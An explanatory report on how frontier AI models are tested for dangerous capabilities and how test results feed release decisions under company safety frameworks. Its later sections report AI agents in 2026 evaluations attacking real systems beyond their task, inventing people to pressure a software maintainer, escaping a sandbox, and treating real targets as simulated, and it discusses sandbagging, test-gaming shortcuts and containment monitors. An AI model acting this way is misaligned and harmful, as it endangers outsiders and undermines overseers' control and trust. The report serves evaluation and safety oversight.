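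On a test with 100 questions, that leaves about 25 for the reported score. If the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about ±20 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a model that solves a third of such problems from one that solves two thirds. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can hold back far more. But tests of dangerous skills are often small because experts have to write them.

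### From a score to a conclusion

Before the full run, evaluators try a few questions to catch bugs and compare the scores with published ones, which can reveal a model that is not working properly. Results for the same model can differ between hosting companies, which may set different limits on how much text it can take in or run it at lower numerical precision. Answers also vary from one run to the next, even with the randomness setting at zero. Evaluators therefore repeat each question and keep complete logs. Where no program can mark the answers, another language model often does, and NAAIMES wants people to check a sample of its marks.

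A score of 40% means little without something to compare it with. For a baseline, testers might give the same tasks to professional hackers, or to beginners with a search engine. The Forum points out that the baseline depends on how much time the participants had, whether they could look things up, and what incentive they had to try. A model could easily outscore experts who were underpaid and gave up after an hour.

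The Forum's 2025 report describes three ways to argue from such results that the risk is low enough. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model does worse than a model already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can usually stop there. If it does about as well as a model that is safe only with certain safeguards, the developer can apply the same ones.

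When the new model is more capable than that, the developer can try to show that a bottleneck remains, for instance that a beginner using the model still falls well short of an expert at writing exploits. If the model gets past every bottleneck the experts can name, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack from beginning to end and see how far the model gets alone, or how far a beginner gets with its help.

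None of the 2023 documents connected results to conclusions in this way. The Forum concedes, though, that its report gives no detailed guidance on thresholds, meaning how much capability is too much. It also doesn't insist that developers write down their methods and scoring rules before they see any results. It mentions this practice, which makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards, but says it may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That is a weak reason to skip it, because a tester can depart from a written plan and record why, much as NAAIMES asks evaluators to document every change to their prompts.

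Sometimes the tests are inconclusive. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it examined belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks. It would have needed more detailed analysis of the threats and deeper testing to reach a firmer conclusion.

### Benchmarks, red teams, agents and trials

| | Automated benchmark | Expert red teaming | Agent task | Uplift trial |
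|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model answers a fixed set of questions | Specialists play the attacker and improvise | The model works alone through many steps, with tools | People attempt a task with or without the model |
| What it measures best | Knowledge and skill compared with other models | Unexpected weaknesses | Ability to carry out a chain of actions | What the model adds to people's own ability |
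| Cost | Low | High in expert time | High in computing and supervision | Highest |
| Main weakness | Often far from real attacks | Hard to repeat or compare | Few runs, and a risk to outsiders | Small samples and artificial conditions |

The same model can look quite different on a benchmark and on an agent task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, estimated to take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

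A reader who saw only the 73% would probably overestimate how reliably the model could carry out a whole attack. The model usually failed, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how close it came. The averages imply that it got through about 18 steps even in failed attempts.

Red teaming is better at finding things nobody thought to put in a benchmark, because a specialist who gets an odd answer can follow it up immediately. The Forum's taxonomy suggests using red teams to find a risk and more systematic tests to measure how common it is. This makes results easier to compare than they were in the 2023 exercises, although someone still has to write the systematic tests.

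Only an uplift trial directly measures how much the model helps a human attacker. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group gets the model, and the other gets ordinary resources such as web search. In biology, the task might be a harmless stand-in for some steps of a dangerous protocol. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups.

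Small trials of this kind can mislead badly. Suppose 40 beginners take part, 20 in each group, and two succeed without the model while five succeed with it. The success rate is two and a half times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put five or more of them in the model group about one time in five. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap, but it would be difficult to recruit 400 beginners for weeks of supervised laboratory work.

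Trials also tend to overestimate what an attacker could do, because the researchers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. They can also underestimate it, since real attackers may have more time or motivation than volunteers. The Forum thinks these studies may be too expensive to run on every model and suggests running them periodically, with developers applying the findings to similar models. However, findings from older models may understate the risk from newer ones.

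NAAIMES gives the most detailed instructions of the four publications, but only for automated tests, mostly question-and-answer ones. It leaves out red teaming, uplift trials, tests of a model's tendencies, and the particular difficulties of testing agents. New evaluators are likely to start with automated tests, so they were a sensible first subject. For the most serious risks, however, automated tests resemble an attack less than the other kinds of test do. The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

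How to test whole products is also unsettled. The Forum told developers in 2024 to test the complete system as well as the model inside it, because filters and other additions change how the system behaves. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) makes a similar case, noting that most research has focused on models although people use systems. Network members agreed early in 2026 that evaluators should test systems, but UK AISI reported that the field had not yet agreed on how.

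### The arithmetic of rare successes

If the model has a 1% chance of breaking into the test network on each independent attempt, a team that runs the test 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no break-ins.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 14%. The team can therefore rule out success rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time. To rule out rates above 1% with the same confidence, the team would need 299 failures in a row.

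An attacker has no reason to stop at 20 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

The result therefore depends on how testers count successes. The model's average score is 1%, but its score on "pass@100", the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, is 63%. NAAIMES tells evaluators to choose the measure that fits their purpose and to report which one they used. For hacking, counting any success is often right, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked and discard the failures. It is less suitable when checking an answer takes a long and dangerous experiment, because one correct laboratory protocol among 99 wrong ones may be of little use to somebody who cannot tell which it is.

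The assumption that runs are independent is also generous. Twenty runs with the same badly worded prompt are all handicapped by it, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Even when runs are independent, a small number of them gives only an imprecise estimate. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on the simulated company network, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

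Running the test more times is the obvious remedy, and it is practical for short automated tasks. For long agent tasks, partial credit helps. The Forum describes tasks of graduated difficulty and scores for incomplete progress, which can show that a model is getting close before it first succeeds, but not how often it would finish. Both the Forum and NAAIMES recommend repeated trials, but neither sets a minimum number, so a developer that ran a test five times could say it had followed the advice.

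### When the test underrates the model

Elicitation can fail because of simple setup errors. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute misconfigured the instructions in some runs of a hacking test in July 2026, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve by permitted means. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken a failure in those runs for a lack of skill.

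Reading the transcripts, especially those of failed runs, is the best protection against this. Testers can then distinguish a model that could not do the task from one that misunderstood the question, lacked a tool or refused. Evaluators cannot read thousands of transcripts, so they use other language models to scan the logs. NAAIMES recommends checking the scanner against human readers, as with an automated marker.

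Methods that nobody has invented yet are harder to account for. Better prompts and tools often appear soon after a model's release, as happened with GPT-3 and step-by-step reasoning. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time and then testing again. Both make sense, but the size of the margin is a guess, and a time limit helps only if the developer can still act when it expires. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

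A success proves that the model has the ability, while a failure proves only that these testers did not find it.

### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

A model's score may also overstate its ability. If the test questions were in its training data, it may be remembering the answers. If it has web access, it may look them up. NAAIMES lists other shortcuts that models take, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment or removing the check that their program fails.

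The Forum recommends publishing some of the questions so that outside experts can judge the test, and hiding the rest. This helps keep the hidden questions from reaching training data through the public internet. It is less effective against a developer training its models on the general format of a well-known test, which can raise scores even if no questions leak. Cutting off web access stops a model from looking up answers but makes the test less realistic. Scanning the transcripts can catch some of the remaining cheating.

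An inflated score is usually less dangerous than one that is too low, because it leads to unnecessary caution. But it can lead to too little caution when the developer uses it as a reference for later models. If leaked questions inflated the score of an older model that was judged safe, a new model that scores slightly lower may look less capable than the older one when it is actually more capable.

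A test can also become "saturated", meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Tests can approach saturation quickly. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and about a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Developers respond with harder tests, which distinguish between models again. However, harder tasks are generally longer and more expensive, so testers run fewer of them, which worsens the statistical problem with rare successes. A saturated test can still show that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to manage hard ones. A strong model passes the easy tasks, which leaves open whether it can do hard ones, so developers increasingly have to rely on simulations or on their safeguards.

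### Too little time

The Forum estimates that comparisons with older models take days because they are mostly automated. Bottleneck tests on a model that may be near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if testers find something worrying. GPT-4, by contrast, had six months of safety work of all kinds.

A developer that pays for enough computers can run 299 automated attempts almost as fast as one, but it cannot speed up a virologist's work in the same way, or shorten a trial in which beginners have to learn laboratory skills. A short testing period therefore favours benchmarks over the methods that most closely resemble real attacks.

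Some developers are exploring ways to start testing earlier, using "snapshots" of a model that is still in training, and then try to confirm that later training has not changed it too much. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. Another option is to install strong safeguards as a precaution, release the model to a limited group and finish testing in parallel. This can work when the developer can cut off access immediately and the danger would build up gradually. The Forum acknowledges that it is a poor choice for harms that come suddenly.

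### The tests that reached outsiders in 2026

Testers measure how well a model can hack by giving it a difficult goal and real tools, switching off the filters that would normally stop it, and running it many times. In 2026, several such tests affected people who had nothing to do with them.

UK AISI first noticed a problem on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI had been running a capture-the-flag challenge, 122 times in all, with seven models. According to its incident report, agents went beyond the task in ten of those runs and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no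 resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The access was meant to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Nobody was watching the runs live. The institute admitted that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had been too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

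Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports this lapse in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke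 into a company's application. At another point in the same test, it stopped after identifying the account it was in as unrelated.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic didn't find until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

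Both organisations paused some tests and changed how they run them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had made the three changes it had promised and resumed most of its testing. Its staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and they monitor tests as they run. They have also revised how they design tests, after the institute promised extra checks that each task has a permitted solution.

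Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, they should run hacking tests in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and confirm before each test that it is sealed. They should first have the model try to break out under close supervision. They should tell the model what it must not do ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims about its surroundings that may be false. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. For its own tests, Anthropic built a program that blocks suspicious actions before they happen and alerts a person.

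Several layers of containment are better than one, because each has already failed somewhere. Anthropic had relied largely on correct configuration, but the configuration was wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a properly sealed sandbox. Instructions are even weaker, and the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns testers not to rely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. It advises them to limit what an agent can reach and to practise shutting it down.

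Restricting a model's internet access makes a test safer but may make it less accurate. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. UK AISI is trying to keep some realism by controlling which connections an agent can make. Testers could measure how much such controls lower a score by running the same harmless tasks with full and restricted access.

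### Models that recognise a test, or think they do

Shevlane and colleagues feared that a model might behave well only while it was being tested. A model might also do badly on purpose, or "sandbag", to hide a dangerous ability. In April 2025 the Forum did not yet consider spontaneous sandbagging a significant risk, but some developers had begun to cross-check answers and examine models' written reasoning for signs of it. A score that is unexpectedly low compared with those of earlier models is another warning sign.

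These checks work best when the model's reasoning is visible. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any run in which the model's output mentions being tested, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody has an established way to measure this unstated recognition. Removing obvious clues and making scenarios more realistic should help, though a more capable model may need fewer clues to recognise a test.

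In the July incident, the model made almost the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

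The testers were arguably partly at fault, since they put the model in an artificial world and then blamed it for believing in it. This applies particularly to Anthropic's own cases, where the models had been told that they were offline and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic accepted that the set-up had contributed, but it also diagnosed "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. The excuse is weaker in UK AISI's case, because in the simulations Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) lists alignment failures among the causes, but adds that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

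If a later model attacked less often in the same simulation but remarked more often that it was being tested, it might have become better behaved or better at spotting the test. Evaluators could not tell which from the number of attacks alone. Anthropic has begun to rerun its own incidents with small changes to the environment and to inspect the models' internal activity, which might eventually separate the two explanations.

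Until then, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model that attacks people because it wrongly believes they are not real is still dangerous. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves much less weight, because it does not show what the model would do outside the test.

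## How test results decide a release

Before a test result can guide a release decision, someone has to define how much capability is too much and what the developer must do if a model reaches that level. This should ideally happen before the result arrives and a launch depends on the answer. Since September 2023, the leading companies have written these decisions down in safety frameworks, which are policies that link thresholds to tests and safeguards.

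### The if-then rule

For the Bletchley summit, Anthropic described the central rule of its framework. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent evaluator METR.

A developer that follows such a rule makes two judgements, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' policies, describes a threshold for each. The first threshold is a level of ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model with no extra safeguards. The developer can still release a model that reaches this level if it adds safeguards and the remaining risk is within the second threshold, the level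 of risk it considers acceptable. In the hospital example, the developer would first ask whether the model could get a beginner through the hard steps of the break-in, and then whether the beginner could still manage them with filters, monitoring and account checks running.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because any help the model gave with biological weapons was either easy to find elsewhere or too unreliable to matter. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

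Level 3 required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model, and deployment measures before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. To pass testing, the model could not give leading experts help that could significantly enable a catastrophe, even after they spent many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get it.

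If a test for level 3 triggered before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine the result. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one and resume training. If the model was close to level 3, training would wait for the safeguards, and if it had already passed level 3, Anthropic would lock down the parameters and consider deleting them. The weak point is that Anthropic itself would judge whether the test was too cautious while an expensive training run was on hold.

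### The 2023 safety buffer in numbers

Developers cannot test a model continuously while it trains, so it may become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, with better training methods counted as extra computing power. The company also designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, aiming for a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

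Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and danger begins at 600. In the worst case, a model passes a test at 99 units and is next tested at 396, four times as much. The second test triggers while the model is still below 600, and effective compute can grow by another half (600 ÷ 396 ≈ 1.5) before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while the testers worked. A fourfold buffer would have left almost no margin.

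The calculation depends on the figure of six, which nobody knew how to measure. To confirm it, testers would have to predict what a model several times larger than the current one could do. If the model actually became dangerous at 300, it would cross that point between the two tests.

Poor elicitation uses up the buffer in the same way. Suppose better prompting would improve the model as much as doubling its effective compute. The model that seemed to be at 99 would really be at 198, and at the next test it would be at 792, well past the danger point. Any shortfall equivalent to more than about a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute could let the model pass the danger point before the next test.

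Both problems occurred in practice. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in steps, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe. The delay hardly matters, but the other two lapses affected the numbers that the buffer depended on.

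Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it then stood, the company could release a model if that case succeeded or if the required safeguards were in place. A written argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but it is harder for an outsider to check because reasonable people can disagree about whether it is strong enough.

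### From one company's policy to a common practice

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

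At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The second promise was much firmer than any of the eight White House commitments, although each company still chose its own thresholds.

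Only a handful of companies had published frameworks when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, issued *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* after the summit. By June 2025 the Forum could cite more than a dozen frameworks, including those of all its members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Each member's framework covered at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

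The rule affected at least one major release. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it launched the model with level-3 safeguards as a precaution. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had revised its level-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, and outsiders were always the main concern at that level. Still, an if-then rule constrains a developer less when the developer can change the required safeguards just before they apply.

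### Compute, capability, uplift and risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares thresholds based on training compute, capability and estimated risk. Companies define some capability thresholds in terms of uplift.

| | Training compute | Capability | Uplift | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Computing power used to train the model | What the model can do in tests | How much better people do with the model than without it | Likelihood and size of the harm |
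| Who can check it | The developer, or an auditor with its records | Anyone with the tests and enough access to the model | A team able to run a controlled trial | Nobody directly, though reviewers can challenge the assumptions |
| How it fails | Misses small but dangerous models and catches large harmless ones | Ignores who will use the model and what defences they face | Trials are small, and the comparison shifts as other tools improve | Too little history to produce reliable numbers |

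Compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer knows it before training starts. It is also the least directly tied to actual harm, because better methods keep producing stronger models from the same computing power. The Forum recommends it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly used compute to schedule its tests.

In the hospital example, the same uplift can produce very different levels of risk, depending on how many people attempt attacks. In the trial described earlier, 10% of beginners succeeded without the model and 25% with it. If 1,000 such beginners try to attack hospitals each year, the model adds 150 successful attacks. If only ten try, it adds one or two.

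A risk threshold takes the number of attackers into account. Aviation regulators use such thresholds, setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have decades of flight data. For AI, the think tank IAPS tentatively suggested in *Responsible Scaling*, as an example, that companies set the bar for level 3 a hundred times lower than the bar for level 4. A company that set level 4 at a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm per year, before safeguards, would therefore set level 3 at one in a million. No company could confirm such figures from experience, because showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster. The estimate would have to come from models of how an attack might unfold and from expert opinion.

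Most frameworks base their thresholds on capability, which the Forum considers a workable compromise between precise compute thresholds and more relevant risk thresholds. Meta instead starts from outcomes, describing the disasters it wants to prevent and asking whether its model would uniquely enable one. The Forum thinks this might also work as a compromise, since scenarios change more slowly than models.

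The wording of an uplift threshold affects how easily testers can apply it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology, but companies have kept changing their own definitions. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set its higher biological threshold at "significantly" helping capable teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. By July, version 3.4 of the policy specified a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. A model reaches the threshold if it lets that team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This definition is much more useful to testers because they know whom to recruit for a trial and what to give the comparison group.

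### Risk that begins with internal use

Employees may use a model for months before customers get it, and some of the worst dangers can arise before release. A thief can copy the parameters as soon as they exist. A misaligned model with access to the company's code could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. If a model speeds up AI research, it does so as soon as researchers start using it, even if the company never sells it. Those who want the rule to apply earlier conclude that a pre-release test comes too late for all these dangers.

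Developers can reply that release is still the step that changes the risk most. A company can monitor a few thousand employees on accounts it controls more easily than millions of strangers, and it can shut off an internal model the same day. Requiring a full assessment before any internal use would also be partly circular, since staff have to use a model to find out what it can do. Models change often during post-training, so requiring weeks of testing for each version could halt safety research along with other work.

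Anthropic tried to cover both stages in 2023 by requiring security before training and deployment measures before internal use. It also promised to log internal use of level-3 models and monitor the logs for attempts by the AI to act in the real world. Its current policy relies more on disclosure, through a Risk Report published every three to six months. These reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, including any that carry out fully autonomous research on a large scale. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model falls into this group, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore have been using the model for weeks before the public reads about the risk, and the next report assesses only in retrospect whether the decision to use it was reasonable.

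Testing a model before release is early enough to address misuse by customers. For theft, sabotage and accelerated research, the critics have the better argument, and the threshold should apply before wide internal use begins. Testing itself requires some internal use, but a developer can limit this to a small team with restricted access before it lets thousands of employees or autonomous research agents use the model.

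### Models that nobody can recall

An if-then rule depends on the developer keeping its safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. Anthropic thought in 2023 that somebody could almost certainly remove refusal training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. Under its level-3 rule, red teams had to attack a model in every form the company offered, including as downloadable parameters. Anthropic acknowledged that this test might be difficult or impossible for an open model to pass, so the rule came close to banning open release at level 3.

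Meta has released many of its models openly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical for the proposed form of release, which may be closed, limited or fully open. A model could therefore be acceptable as an online service but not as a download.

People who favour stricter treatment of open models can point out that the developer cannot reverse the release. If someone later finds a better prompting method, the developer cannot tighten its filters in response, so it needs a larger safety margin for abilities that its tests missed.

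Supporters of openness answer that withholding a model also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings, and small firms can adapt it without depending on a supplier. Supporters also argue that one more open model adds little danger if people can already download a similar one. Microsoft's framework takes this into account by measuring a model's uplift against what is already available, including open-weight models.

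That last argument is strong for the tenth model with a given ability but gives no support to the first. The first open model to cross a threshold also permanently lowers the standard, since every later developer can include it in the comparison. Open and closed models can reasonably share a capability threshold, provided the developer tests the open one after deliberately retraining it for harm and gives no credit for safeguards that a downloader can delete. Under those conditions, the two thresholds in the if-then rule become one, because a retrained model that is too dangerous to release without safeguards is also too dangerous to release openly.

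### When a rival releases first

By 2025 several frameworks covered the case where a developer follows its rule and holds back a model, but a competitor releases an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its requirements if a rival has verifiably released a similar system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep stronger safeguards than the rival. Google said it might adopt some measures only if other companies adopted similar ones, because the measures would otherwise have much less social value.

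Anthropic moved towards this position gradually. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' language models in its baseline, citing the danger of a "race to the bottom". It would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. A later version of its policy let the company reconsider its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then keep more conservative safeguards than that developer and call for regulation.

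The best argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may protect nobody. A criminal refused by a careful developer can use a less careful competitor's model instead, and the careful developer loses customers and influence. A rule fixed in 2023 also takes no account of later changes, such as better defences or more widely available information.

However, if every company compares its model with the latest one on the market, the total risk can rise even though no single release seems to add much. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise attackers' chances of success by up to 10% over existing tools. Eight successive releases at that limit would more than double those chances (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though every company obeyed the rule. A single irresponsible developer could also shift the baseline for everyone else.

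The argument from rivals also fails for some dangers. Someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from one model gains little from a second that offers the same help. But if two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster on its own, the combined chance is about 2%. A sensible clause would therefore let a developer take rivals into account for misuse but not for sabotage or loss of control. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could have that effect if the company applied it strictly.

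### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic called safety a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

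For each threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do. A second list contains those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it does not promise to meet alone. Anthropic (2026) also presented the change as a way to be more open about its decisions. Its Risk Reports must state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the additional risk looks small compared with that from other developers' models. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on that comparison, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also sets safety goals in a public roadmap and grades them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

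Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation where the 2023 rule was most needed.

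Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some now thought AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. The change also mattered outside the company because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, laws in California, New York and the EU had drawn on frameworks like Anthropic's. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had included a specific warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

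The defence is right about the text, but outsiders valued the pause commitment because it was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. Anthropic's models were also getting closer to the thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the existing threshold for automating AI research, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work that crossing the threshold would have required. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it gives competitors much less reason to believe that Anthropic would pause even if they did not.

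### A threshold met by expectation

The first major test of the new rule came nine months later and concerned the pace of AI research. By then, Anthropic had defined two ways of meeting its threshold for automated AI research. The first was for models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase.

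To illustrate the second route, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective compute. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. It could then exceed the sixfold buffer of 2023 between two tests six months apart.

In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In Anthropic's illustration, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, a difference too small to separate a safe pace from a dangerous one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*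 (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

METR also studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the speedup to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Readers cannot fully check that conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

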